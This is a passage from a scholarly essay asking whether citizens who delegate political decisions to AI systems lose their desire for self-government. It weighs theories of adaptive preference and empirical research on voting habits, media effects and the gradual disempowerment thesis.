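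Colburn argues that Elster never fully explains what separates adapted preferences from deliberately planned ones. The difference can't be that adaptation is unconscious, because hunger is also unconscious and doesn't reduce anyone's autonomy. Nor can it be that planners fit their wants to a higher-order preference, meaning a preference about what to want, because that preference may itself be an adaptation. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a wife who has learned to want to be obedient, and who stifles her dislike of washing the dishes.

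Colburn proposes a test of *covert influence* instead. A preference isn't independent if what really explains it could do so only while the person was unaware of it. The fox's belief that the grapes are sour fails this test, because the fox couldn't keep believing it after realizing that it came only from being unable to reach them. The swimmer's preference passes, since the swimmer can know exactly what part the knee played and still want to swim.

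A citizen who lets an AI system decide how she votes passes both tests if she does so because it has read the ballot measures and she hasn't, a reason she can give without embarrassment. She fails both if she came to believe that voting is for fools only because her vote had stopped counting. However, Elster's definition leaves out much of what worries people about AI. Someone who could take part in politics but prefers television isn't adapting to the lack of an option.

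The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that people constantly fit their wants to their options and are often right to, because longing for the impossible wastes a life. On his test, whether an adaptive preference is worth pursuing depends on the person's own appraisal of it. Others should therefore respect the preference of a citizen who says after some thought, "I stopped caring about politics when it became pointless, and I'm better for it." The test is sensible for someone who stops wanting to run after ruining their knees. It is less convincing when somebody removed the option on purpose, because the citizen's healthy adjustment then benefits whoever removed it.

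### Tests based on flourishing

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum lists central capabilities that everyone should have, including the ability to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. If people lack that capability, their contentment doesn't excuse the lack. The underlying idea, set out by Sen and Williams in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), is that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it, because people under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience that would have led them to desire it.

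The obvious objection to Nussbaum's list is that it is paternalistic, because a philosopher is telling contented people that they don't know their own good, and a government could use the list to force them to attend political meetings. Her main defence is that the list covers capabilities, not activities. A citizen who can take part in politics is free not to, just as someone with plenty of food is free to fast. So a citizen who hands politics to AI passes Nussbaum's test as long as she could still take part effectively.

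Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) sets a narrower test. A preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we would expect her to change it in better ones. The last condition is a prediction, so it can be wrong. Khader also doesn't treat people with such preferences as incapable of choosing, and wants outsiders to work out with them what should change. If villagers have handed their decisions to an AI system and say they don't mind, Khader's approach would be to talk to them, improve their options, and then see whether they still don't mind.

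Paternalism is also less of a problem here than with most things people give up, because citizens hold their say in government jointly. If two-thirds of a country let its institutions of self-government lapse, the other third lose their say too, as do people not yet born. Objecting on their behalf isn't paternalistic, just as it isn't paternalistic to stop one heir from selling the family house without asking the others.

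### When someone else shapes the want

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes asks whether someone else's power shaped a preference. The powerful can win an open dispute or keep it off the agenda. They can also shape what other people want, so that those people never have a grievance to raise. Lukes calls this the third dimension of power. In his account, someone exercises power over people by affecting them in a way that goes against their interests. He defines those interests as what people would choose if they were free of that power.

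Nobody can observe that choice directly, so Lukes relied on comparisons. One came from Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed air pollution controls in 1949, while Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. People in Gary presumably disliked dirty air as much as their neighbours did, since nearly everyone does. It is harder to presume that people who give up self-governance would rather keep it, because plenty of people would be glad to do less governing.

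A citizen who hands politics to AI is subject to this kind of power if the company or government behind the system encouraged her to stop caring about politics and she would otherwise have kept a say that it was in her interest to keep. She isn't subject to it if she stopped caring without anyone's encouragement, which would be true of much of the drift that Tocqueville described.

The republican idea of freedom covers some of these cases. It holds that people are unfree when someone has arbitrary and unaccountable power over them, whether or not that person uses it. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already gives algorithms and the companies behind them such power over individuals and elections. La Boétie made a similar argument about kings, saying that nobody can be sure a master will stay kind, because he can be cruel whenever he likes.

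### Ines, Walter and Noor

These tests agree about some people and disagree about others.

Ines used to spend two weekends before every election reading about the ballot measures. For two elections she compared an AI assistant's recommendations with her own choices, and they nearly always matched. Now the assistant fills in a draft ballot, which she checks and signs. She knows who makes the assistant, and she could go back to doing the work herself.

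Walter spent years persuading his town to hold public planning hearings. Then the town moved planning to an automated system. The hearings continue, but none has changed a decision since. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes this on a national scale, where people still vote but the important decisions lose any connection to citizens and even to politicians. Walter has stopped going to the hearings. He says they were always a circus and that he is happier without them.

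Noor, Walter's granddaughter, has never known a hearing to change anything. It bothers her about as much as having no say over the tides.

| Test | Ines, who delegates | Walter, content after the loss | Noor, who never had a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Free: her option stayed open | Adapted | Unclear: she had no earlier want to lose |
| Colburn | Free | Adapted, if his contentment depends on not seeing its cause | Probably free: she can know that her upbringing explains it |
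| Bruckner | Worth respecting if she endorses it | Worth respecting if he endorses it | Worth respecting if she endorses it |
| Nussbaum | Acceptable: she can still take part | Unjust, however he feels | Unjust, however she feels |
| Khader | Acceptable | Adapted, if a working hearing would win him back | Adapted, if a real say would change her mind |
| Lukes | No objection, unless the supplier steered her | Subject to power, if he would have kept his say without the town's influence | The same, but much harder to show |

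Ines does well on every test. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines people becoming "happy slaves" of a superior AI that chooses their dinner, partners and votes. The phrase doesn't fit Ines, because she can dismiss her assistant, but that may change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI delegate may keep serving a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing her ability to revise it. Ines told the assistant her priorities years ago. If she stops reading the reasons it gives, she may never come across an argument that would have changed her priorities.

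Walter spent years fighting for the hearings and began to criticize them only after they stopped affecting decisions, which suggests that his preference is adapted. Even so, he may have learned something true about hearings. The best test would be to hold a hearing that could change a decision and see whether he comes.

The tests give different answers in Noor's case, for the same reason that the Spartans' reply was weak. Her upbringing made her indifferent to having a say, just as a cousin's upbringing in a working democracy made him want one. The origins of the two preferences therefore can't decide between them, but a choice made after trying both ways of life might. Offering Noor the option may not be enough, since in a Beijing experiment described later, free access to uncensored news made little difference until the researchers also encouraged students to use it.

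### How people adjust to restrictions

Psychologists have tested whether something like sour grapes happens in politics. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) gave a survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each survey opened with one of five forecasts, presented as expert predictions, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them.

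The more likely a candidate's victory seemed, the more desirable partisans found it, even when he belonged to the other party. (For Democrats judging Bush, this effect fell just short of statistical significance.) The forecast didn't change the preferences of people with no party. Party loyalty still mattered far more than the forecast, so partisans softened their preferences but didn't abandon them.

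In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that tuition had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of going up or down, by a large or a small amount. They minded a large increase less when it was more likely, and wanted a large cut less when it was less likely. The odds of a small change did not have this effect. People seem to rationalise outcomes only when they have a stake in them. If so, the citizens quickest to disparage a say they have lost may be those who once valued it, like Walter.

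People sometimes resist instead, valuing a freedom more when someone threatens it, which psychologists call *reactance*. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, argued that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain. They told 76 undergraduates that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some read nothing more, some read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and some read that it would do so if most officials voted for the change, which was likely. Students told the change was certain favoured it more than those who read nothing more. Students told it was only likely favoured it less, though that difference was marginal (p = 0.06). Both effects came from students who drove often.

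In the second experiment, 258 Americans said how much it mattered to them to use a phone while driving. People cared less about using one when a ban was certain. They cared more when officials might still reject the ban, even if the chance of rejection was quite small. Neither effect appeared among people who read that the ban was in India, so participants probably hadn't simply inferred that a law certain to pass must be a good law.

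People also seem to accept a change more once it takes effect. The psychologist Kristin Laurin studied three such changes in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the first being San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, the 50 residents surveyed in the week after the ban began liked it more than the 29 surveyed the day before. These samples are too small to provide strong evidence.

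The second, more revealing study concerned an Ontario ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, smokers reported how much of their smoking they did in these places, then answered the same question again later. The 127 who answered again two days before the ban took effect gave much the same figures. The 121 who answered two days after it took effect recalled doing less of their smoking there than they had first reported. They seem to have adjusted their memories so that the ban appeared to restrict them less.

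Laurin's preregistered third study surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, shortly before his January inauguration, and during the three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many participants had become more positive about him as had become more negative. The shift appeared even among people who had preferred another candidate or thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. But millions of people joined the Women's March against him during the same three days. A modest average shift towards acceptance can therefore coexist with enormous opposition, and three days is too short to show whether the shift lasts.

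People sometimes come to approve of a change simply because they have learned more about it. *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers* followed bar staff in Scotland through a smoking ban. Beforehand, 40% feared that fewer people would visit bars, and afterwards only 14% thought so, presumably because they could see the customers. Elster distinguished learning from adaptation partly by whether the old preference returns when the old option becomes available again. In the Trump study, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing*, the shift also appeared among people who said they had learned nothing new, which learning doesn't easily explain. Still, not every defence of the status quo is an excuse. Mitchell and Tetlock, in *Disentangling Reasons and Rationalizations*, present evidence that people's justifications are not mere by-products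 of a need to defend existing arrangements and can influence policy in their own right.

### A loss that nobody announces

Participants in the election, driving, smoking and inauguration studies all knew about the change because a researcher or a government had told them. Citizens who lose influence to AI might never be told that it is happening, or when. Their council would go on meeting, but each year they could change slightly fewer of its decisions.

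At first, then, neither reaction should occur. People don't resist a threat they can't see, and they have no reason to rationalise a loss they don't know about. Someone who gets a building permit in ten minutes instead of ten weeks, for example, probably won't ask who can still overrule the planning office. If such people are content, it is because they are mistaken about the facts, which is closer to deception than to an adapted preference. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found something similar on a small scale. Participants reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, and also when somebody did but their mental resources were limited.

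People may come to value self-government less when they discover that they have already lost it. In the 2012 experiments, participants pushed back against restrictions that might still fail, but valued a freedom less once they were certain to lose it. Most laws go through a stage when they might still fail. An unannounced loss of self-government can skip this stage, and may look complete and permanent by the time citizens discover it. However, the experiments were about speed limits and phones, which are very different from self-government. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalise a restriction that was sudden or abhorrent enough, such as the state arranging all marriages. Suddenness is less likely to protect self-government if people lose it gradually.

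Some evidence suggests that people would notice earlier. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that people appreciated the benefits of AI in public administration but still felt they had lost control over democratic decisions. It warns of "failure by success", in which services improve while support for the system weakens. If people feel this loss without prompting, they would soon notice an AI takeover of local government.

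Acceptance that depends on a loss seeming permanent may also be fragile. Laurin and colleagues, writing during the Arab uprisings, suggested that citizens rationalise a regime while it seems permanent and can turn against it once they see similar regimes fall. If that is right, adapted preferences could reverse quickly, which counts against premise 4, the claim that the loss doesn't correct itself. Rulers would also have a reason to make every change look final.

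### When handing over a say is acceptable

None of the writers discussed here proposes the following criterion, which combines parts of their tests. Handing one's say to an AI system is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

1. **Formation.** People came to prefer it while they still had a real say, and no one who gains from it brought them to it by covert influence.
2. **Knowledge.** They still prefer it after learning how they came to do so, what they have given up and who gains.
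3. **Reversal.** They can take their say back, and anyone who didn't hand theirs over still has it.

The right to take back a delegated power is useless without the skill to exercise that power, and citizens taking back self-government also need institutions that respond to them. Suppose a country could vote to dismiss its AI administrator, but would then go without pensions for eighteen months while it trained replacements. That country would fail the third condition. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* lists similar requirements for agency, including the ability to refuse or leave, to revise one's aims and to help govern the systems that structure one's choices.

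The third condition, that people can easily take their say back, matters most. If it holds, a failure on either of the others calls for better information or a trial period, and nothing has to be forbidden. If it doesn't, even a well-informed and enthusiastic majority shouldn't go ahead, because the choice would bind everyone else in the country and their children. Other irrevocable choices that free people make, such as taking religious vows, mainly bind the people who make them.

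The knowledge condition also depends on whether the choice can be reversed. If officials explained the whole arrangement to Walter and said it was permanent, the 2012 experiments suggest that he might value his say even less, and a survey would record this as informed consent. His answer would be stronger evidence of consent if he could still get his hearings back. Even then, facts alone may not be enough. *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA* found that people changed their views on harmful legal drugs once researchers corrected their beliefs about the harm, but their views on less harmful illegal drugs seemed less sensitive to the facts.

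Ines meets all three conditions as long as she can still fill in a ballot without help. Walter fails the first and probably the third. Noor can't meet the first, whatever she thinks of politics, because she never had a say to give up. Someone would have to give her a say that affects decisions, let her have it long enough to learn how to use it, and then ask whether she wants to keep it. If she then gave it up, there would be little to object to, provided she could ask for it again.

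## Whether taking part creates the desire to take part

Noor doesn't care about planning hearings because she has never known one to matter. If she is typical, people learn to want a say in decisions by having one, and a society that gives its citizens less practice will produce more people like her. This is the first half of premise 2. The classic argument for it is in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill.

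### Mill's good despot

People in Mill's day often said that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if someone could guarantee a good monarch. For the sake of argument, Mill supposes a monarch who knows what is going on in every district, makes good laws, taxes people fairly and appoints honest officials. He points out that this is a huge concession, because no human being has enough hours in the day to do all of this. An AI system running in thousands of copies might be able to do it.

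Mill argues that even this ruler would leave people passive:

1. Under a perfect despot, people have no voice in their collective affairs and no prospect of one.
2. Nearly everybody needs the prospect of some practical result before they will take the trouble to think a matter through.
3. So most people stop informing themselves about public questions. The few who carry on know politics the way someone who has never held a tool knows carpentry.
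4. Feeling depends on action, so people who have nothing to do for their country stop caring about it.
5. Their attention goes to their material interests and, once somebody has provided for those, to the amusements of private life.

People in this condition treat bad government like bad weather, as something they can't change. Mill concluded that in an advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one. He thought the mild rule of Augustus had left the Romans without enough spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

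Steps 2 and 4 are claims about psychology, and Mill had little evidence for them. He relied mostly on the brilliance of Athens and on crude stereotypes about whole nations. A more useful example was his comparison of Englishmen who had served on juries or in parish offices with men who had only worked as clerks or behind a counter. He thought the first group had wider ideas because their service made them weigh interests other than their own.

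Another passage in the same chapter weakens Mill's argument. He says that anything that exercises people's minds makes them want to use those minds more freely, so a despot who educates his subjects will teach them to demand control of their own lives. His example is the French philosophers of the eighteenth century, whom the Jesuits had taught. If he is right, people can come to want a say without ever having had one, as did the women who campaigned for the vote without having voted in a national election. Taking part in politics may still strengthen the desire, and people who stop taking part may lose some of it.

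### Voting as a habit

Voting is the easiest kind of participation to study, because election offices record who turned out. People who vote in one election tend to vote in the next, but that may only be because some people are more interested in politics than others. To isolate the effect of voting itself, researchers need something that changes who votes in one election and doesn't otherwise affect who votes in the next.

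In *Voting May Be Habit‐Forming*, Gerber, Green and Shachar (2003) ran the first direct test of whether voting once makes people more likely to vote again. Before the November 1998 election, they randomly chose some of 25,200 registered voters to receive letters or a visit from a canvasser urging them to vote. According to J-PAL, 63.3% of the people whom the campaign brought to the polls in 1998 voted again in the 1999 local election, compared with 16.6% of otherwise equivalent people who had stayed at home.

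Nobody can tell which individuals voted only because of a letter, so researchers work out the effect by division:

*effect of voting once on voting again = difference in later turnout ÷ difference in first turnout*

Suppose a letter raises turnout by 8 percentage points, and two years later the people who got it are still 1 point more likely to vote than people who didn't. If the letter itself no longer has any effect by then, voting the first time raised the chance of voting again by 12.5 points (1 divided by 8) among people who voted only because of the letter.

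Coppock and Green (2016), in *Is Voting Habit Forming?*, followed up three larger experiments of this kind. In the earliest, before Michigan's August 2006 primary, researchers sent some households a letter that listed which of their neighbours had voted in the past and promised an updated list after the primary. This raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points. Using all the letters in the experiment, Coppock and Green estimated that voting in that primary made people 13.5 points more likely to vote in the August 2008 primary, 12.6 points more likely in August 2010 and 8.9 points more likely in August 2012. It also raised their turnout in the November 2006 general election, but not in later November elections. These people seem to have acquired a habit of voting in August primaries, which is much narrower than a desire to take part in politics.

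The same paper used voting records from 17 states to compare people who turned 18 just before an election with people who turned 18 just after. Voting in 2008 raised the chance of voting in 2012 by about 12 percentage points, and the effect of a first vote hardly faded for up to 20 years. The habit was stronger among people who were already likely to vote and among those who didn't move house.

Democratic Audit's *Studies of turnout as a ‘habit’ seem to overestimate the significance* (2016) describes work by Maciej Górecki that disputes this interpretation. He thinks voting habits have more to do with social maturation than with early experience of elections. Maturation may explain much of the rise in turnout as people get older, but it doesn't easily explain a difference between people born a few days apart.

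In *Habit Formation in Voting*, Fujiwara, Meng and Vogl (2016) used rain instead of letters or birthdays. Rain on election day keeps some people at home, but it is unrelated to how interested they are or how hard it will be to vote four years later. They studied presidential elections from 1952 to 2012 in about 3,100 US counties and found that each percentage point of turnout lost to rain in one election lowered turnout in the next by 0.6 to 1.0 points.

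This is larger than the figure of about half a point from the 1998 letters and visits, possibly because people influence one another. If your neighbours stop voting, you may hear less about the election and feel less pressure to vote. But even a very wet election day lowers turnout by only about 0.37 points, and the midterm elections gave no clear evidence of habit.

### When the law makes people vote

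The Swiss canton of Vaud began fining citizens who missed a federal referendum in 1925, and apart from a break during the Second World War, it was still doing so in 1948. The fine was two francs, more than an hour's wage for an ordinary worker, and the police came to the house to collect it. If repetition were enough to create a lasting habit of voting, Vaud should have had a great many committed voters by then.

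Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2018), in *Compulsory voting, habit formation, and political participation*, studied turnout in the Swiss canton of Vaud before, during and after it fined non-voters. Average turnout in federal referendums was 46% before compulsion, 84% during it and 35% afterwards. Because turnout was changing across Switzerland, they also compared Vaud with a weighted average of other cantons that closely matched its turnout before compulsion began in 1925. Compulsory voting raised turnout by about 30 points relative to this comparison, but the difference disappeared soon after abolition.

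Bechtel and colleagues also calculated how much a lasting habit might have raised turnout. By 1940, about 45,000 of the canton's roughly 101,000 eligible voters had reached voting age under compulsion. If just half of them had formed the habit, turnout should have stayed about 22 points higher. The researchers found no lasting increase. *Compulsory Voting, Voter Turnout and Asymmetrical Habit-formation* (2017) found a similar pattern on a smaller scale in Austria. It compared towns on either side of a border between two states with different voting rules. Compulsion raised turnout by 3.4 points, but the increase disappeared after abolition.

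One plausible reason why people kept voting after a letter but not after a fine is that a fine replaces people's own reasons for voting, so few remain when the fine is removed. The Austrian study suggests that compulsion may have crowded out intrinsic motivation. *Compulsory Voting and Dissatisfaction with Democracy* (Singh 2018) found that compulsory voting makes people who already dislike democracy more dissatisfied with it.

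The other reason, which seems to me at least as likely on the evidence, is that letters and fines affect different people.

Letters urging people to vote bring out those who were already considering it, while fines for not voting bring out nearly everyone. This fits Coppock and Green's finding that the voting habit is strongest among people who were already likely to vote. Practice seems to strengthen an existing inclination to vote, but to do little for people who have none.

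### Why a habit is not yet a desire

Economists often describe the decision to vote with a simple inequality. A person votes if

*pB + D > C*

where *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *B* is how much the person cares who wins, *D* is the value of the act of voting itself, and *C* is the cost in time and trouble. Past voting could create a habit by changing any of these.

Fujiwara and colleagues tried to find out why voting becomes a habit. If voting made people care more about the result, the habit should be stronger where a single vote was more likely to matter, but it wasn't. If voting made people think their vote was more powerful, backing the winner should have encouraged them, but there was no sign that it did. The costs of voting didn't seem to explain the habit either, because the effect was about as large in places that did not remove inactive voters from the register.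 That left *D*, which covers civic duty, social pressure and any pleasure in voting. They reached this answer by elimination and could not test it directly.

Even if they are right, a person can value the act of voting without wanting any power. In Hadshar's imagined country, where elections continue but no longer decide anything important, such people would keep voting. Conversely, Priya, who read the budget and found nothing worth fighting, strongly wants a say but rarely attends.

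Some studies have measured attitudes as well as turnout. In *Is Voting Transformative?*, Holbein, Rangel and colleagues (2023) combined a large survey of young Americans with a meta-analysis of every study they could find that isolated the effects of voting. People who had been induced to vote went on to vote at much higher rates than similar people who had not, but their broader attitudes and behaviour were no different.

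A recent change in Belgium made it possible to test whether people lose interest in politics when they stop voting. Voting had been compulsory there since 1893. Flanders ended the requirement for its local elections in October 2024, while the rest of the country kept it. *Forcing people to vote doesn't make them more engaged citizens, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Dieter Stiers and Shane Singh surveyed Belgians four times that year, starting with 6,067 people and ending with 2,744. Flemish turnout fell from about 92% in 2018 to about 63%, but political interest, knowledge, efficacy and satisfaction with democracy changed in the same way in Flanders as in the rest of Belgium. Even the people who said they had stopped voting lost no measurable interest.

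Flemings who stopped voting once it was no longer compulsory may already have had little interest in politics. *Abolishing Compulsory Voting* (Hooghe and Stiers, 2025) found that people with little political interest were among those most likely to drop out. More than a century of compulsory voting had evidently not made all Flemings interested in politics.

The Belgian result covers only the first few weeks after a single local election, and everyone had been obliged to vote in national elections that June. Attitudes may change more slowly than behaviour. Voting also demands much less of citizens than the kind of participation Mill had in mind. A voter spends perhaps an hour marking a ballot alone, while a juror has to listen to other people, argue with them and reach a decision that someone will carry out. These studies give good reason to doubt that voting creates a desire for self-governance,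 but they can't rule out that jury service does.

### What public services teach

Most people deal with government far more often through its services than by voting, and those dealings give them some idea of whether speaking up is worthwhile. Soss (1999), in *Lessons of Welfare*, studied this among people on welfare in the United States. A programme's design affects what happens when clients ask questions or complain, and from this they form beliefs about whether asserting themselves will help. They then assume that the rest of government works the same way. Soss concluded that these beliefs help explain who becomes politically active.

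This is close to Mill's second step, in which people make an effort only if it might have an effect. It also describes how someone becomes like Leon, who wants a say but thinks the council would find a way around his vote. Soss's findings are more about efficacy than desire, since a welfare client who has learned to keep quiet may still be furious.

Social Security, the US public pension, has had the opposite effect. In the 1950s, when the pension was modest and covered only a fraction of older people, older people took less part in politics than the young. They became more active as the programme grew. Richer people normally do more in politics, but *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell, 2002) found that when the issue is Social Security, poorer pensioners are more likely than richer ones to vote, donate and especially write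 letters, partly because they depend more on the money.

Here, the people who need the state most are the ones who write to it, whereas Tocqueville expected people to grow passive under a state that supplied their needs. A pension gives its recipients something definite to defend, and they know whom to blame if it shrinks. They may, however, be defending an income rather than a right to govern, and whether payments from AI revenue would have the same effect depends on what leverage the recipients have.

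Broadstreet's *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act* distinguishes two ways a programme can make people more politically active. It can give them money, which makes taking part easier, or it can teach them something about government and their own influence. Only the second is practice in Mill's sense. Programmes also serve different kinds of people, and *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* points out that researchers have struggled to separate a programme's effects on its recipients from differences that existed beforehand. Someone who has just lost a job and a home might avoid politics even if welfare staff treated them politely.

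In a later review, Campbell (2012) attributes these effects to features of a programme's design, including how large and visible its benefits are and how easily people can trace them to the government. The benefits of an automated service could be hard to notice even if it worked perfectly. If the AI service in the imagined city repairs a road before anyone complains, residents get a good road but no evidence that complaining works. If it answers complaints, explains its decisions and changes them when residents are right, residents might learn to complain more.

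### Television and broadband

Television offered people something easier to do than politics long before AI did. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the American political scientist Robert Putnam argued that television had helped reduce attendance at clubs, committees and public meetings by keeping people at home. He found that each extra hour of television a day was associated with roughly 10% less of most kinds of civic activity, and guessed that electronic entertainment might explain about a quarter of the decline in civic engagement. But the association might instead arise because people who don't care for meetings have more time to watch television.

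The economist Matthew Gentzkow avoided this problem in *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006). American cities got television at different times in the 1940s and 1950s, partly because the government stopped issuing new station licences for several years. Gentzkow compared turnout in places that got it early and places that got it late, and estimated that television explains between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s.

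His explanation differs from Putnam's. When television arrived, people spent less time on newspapers and radio, which carried more political news, and came to know less about politics. Turnout fell most in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered and television largely ignored. So people may have stayed home because they knew less about the choice, not because they had lost the desire to vote. Fujiwara and colleagues add that habit may explain some of the media's long-run effect on turnout, since people who miss one election are less likely to vote in the next.

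Broadband had a similar effect in Germany. Oliver Falck, Robert Gold and Stephan Heblich, in *E-lections* (2014), estimated it using the fact that homes more than about 4.2 kilometres from a telephone exchange could not easily get a fast connection. Places with better access had lower turnout, apparently because people watched less television and used the internet for entertainment. Television, earlier the distraction, was now the source of news that the internet displaced. The effect on turnout seems to depend on how much politics people encounter in the new medium compared with the old one.

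Lower turnout didn't always mean people had given up on politics. Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio found in *Politics 2.0* (2018) that broadband reduced turnout in Italian parliamentary elections up to 2008 but also helped local protest groups form online. When those groups joined together as the Five Star Movement and stood for parliament, turnout largely recovered. Many of the people who had stopped voting were evidently still willing to vote for a party they liked.

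The evidence for a deeper change comes from Italian children. In the 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels, which at first showed almost nothing but entertainment, reached some towns several years before others. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei found that towns with early access gave Berlusconi's party about one percentage point more of the vote when he first stood in 1994, and that the effect lasted for five elections. People who had watched these channels as children were less civically engaged as adults and did worse on cognitive tests. Older viewers also moved towards Berlusconi, but probably because they had got used to his channels and went on to watch their news. The average effect is small, and voting for a populist is still a way of taking part in politics. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that an entertaining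 technology can change people's civic attitudes for decades if it reaches them early enough.

Entertainment can also make people more content with a government they never chose. Most East Germans could receive West German television, but the signal didn't reach the area around Dresden. In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller used surveys from the regime's last years to show that people who could watch it were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its government. They suggest that viewers used it mostly as an escape. Dresden may have differed from other places in ways they couldn't measure, and people in a dictatorship may not answer surveys honestly. The contentment did little to protect the government. The mass protests that helped bring it down in 1989 began in Leipzig, where people could watch West German television.

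### How much of this carries over to AI

For adults who already have some political experience, the link between taking part and wanting to take part looks weak. Voting once makes people more likely to vote again, often by 10 percentage points or more, but mainly among people already inclined to vote. The studies that also measured attitudes found almost no change in them. Experience seems to have more effect on whether people believe that speaking up works, although the evidence is mostly correlational. If AI led these adults to take part in politics less for a few years, they would probably vote less and might expect less from government, but there is little reason to think they would stop wanting a say.

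The evidence for Mill's view is stronger among people who never had the practice. Coppock and Green cite earlier research showing that American women who reached adulthood before they could vote voted at lower rates long after 1920. Social expectations of women may explain this as much as lack of practice does. But together with the evidence on Italian children, it suggests that childhood and early adulthood matter most. If so, lack of practice would weaken the desire to take part mainly as one generation replaces another, and surveys of today's adults could miss the decline for twenty years.

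These comparisons are also less reliable because an AI assistant, unlike television, can read the ballot measures for people and recommend how to vote. In terms of the inequality, this lowers *C*, the cost of voting, which should raise turnout. But Ines, who signs a ballot that her assistant has filled in, could vote in every election for forty years without weighing a single public question. She would keep the habit of voting but get none of the practice that Mill cared about. Experiments on AI and motivation come closer to testing how that affects a person than turnout studies do.

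Mill's remark about the Jesuits suggests that the desire to take part might also come from outside politics. If people learn to want control by using their minds on anything that matters, they can learn it at work, in a union or on the committee of a football club, and bring it to politics later. An AI system that took over the city budget would leave them these other places to learn it, unless it also took over their jobs, the union's negotiations and the club's accounts.

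## What happens when rulers no longer need their citizens

People may also lose interest in politics because they would rather do other things. Benjamin Constant, a Swiss-French writer and politician, gave this explanation in an 1819 lecture, *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*. He compared the citizens of ancient republics, who voted on laws and wars in the public square, with people of his own day, who mostly wanted to be left alone to trade, worship and enjoy themselves. He thought the change was reasonable, because an ancient citizen could feel that his vote mattered, while a citizen of a large modern state is one among millions and almost never sees his vote make a difference. The Athenians also had time for politics because slaves did much of their work.

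Constant therefore favoured representative government, which he compared to a rich man hiring stewards. A sensible rich man still watches his stewards, but Constant worried that people absorbed in private pleasures would stop watching their representatives and give up their share of power too easily. He expected rulers to encourage this, because they are glad to spare people every trouble "except those of obeying and paying".

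He was much less worried that people would be unable to resist. He thought commerce had made them less interested in power but also given them more of it, because governments had come to depend on credit and people could hide their money or move it abroad. AI could reverse both effects. If machines did the work that slaves did in Athens, people would have time for politics again. But a government that got its money from machines might not care whether its citizens lent it money, paid taxes or left the country.

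### How states came to need people

The second half of premise 2 is that people's desire for a say depends on being needed. The fullest account of how rulers might stop needing people is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues. Their argument goes like this:

1. Economies and states serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
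2. People influence them in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because businesses, tax offices and armies can't run without them.
3. Once AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, businesses and governments will no longer need people. Competition will push even reluctant ones to switch, since those that keep relying on people will fall behind.
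4. Deliberate influence then weakens too. Workers can't win much by striking if nobody needs their work.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich from AI, for example, can lobby for laws that favour more of it.
6. In the end, people can't command resources or affect what happens to them.

People easily overlook the influence they have without trying, because no society has ever been without it. Kulveit and his colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and soldiers. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments educated their people in order to compete economically. Both countries became democracies within about two generations. These examples fit the argument but can't prove it, since historians still disagree about what causes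 democracy.

Rough arithmetic shows how much leverage people could lose. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour. If a fifth of workers went on strike, output might fall by about 12%, which is a fifth of 60%. If AI did so much of the work that labour's share fell to 5%, the same strike would reduce output by about 1%, and employers could wait for it to end. The real difference might be larger, because a strike today also stops machines that need people to run them.

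*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 essay, similarly argues that with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, a ruler would need the loyalty of fewer informants, police officers and soldiers. It suggests that the leverage ordinary people have had since industrialisation may be a historical exception.

### Losing leverage and losing motivation

People have leverage if they can make rulers worse off for ignoring them, and motivation if they want to use that leverage. Writers on AI often don't distinguish between the two, although most of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is about leverage.

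| What changes | What people lose | Would they still want a say? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do most of the work | The power to strike | Yes |
| Machines do the policing and fighting | Officers who might refuse orders, and the threat of revolt | Yes |
| The state lives on taxes from AI | The bargaining power of taxpayers | Disputed |
| The state pays everyone an income | An income that doesn't depend on the state | Disputed |
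| Machines make most news and entertainment | Control over what shapes their wants | Perhaps not |

*Gradual Disempowerment* says that in states funded by oil, people who pay no taxes take less part in politics. This is a claim about motivation, but the paper doesn't test it.

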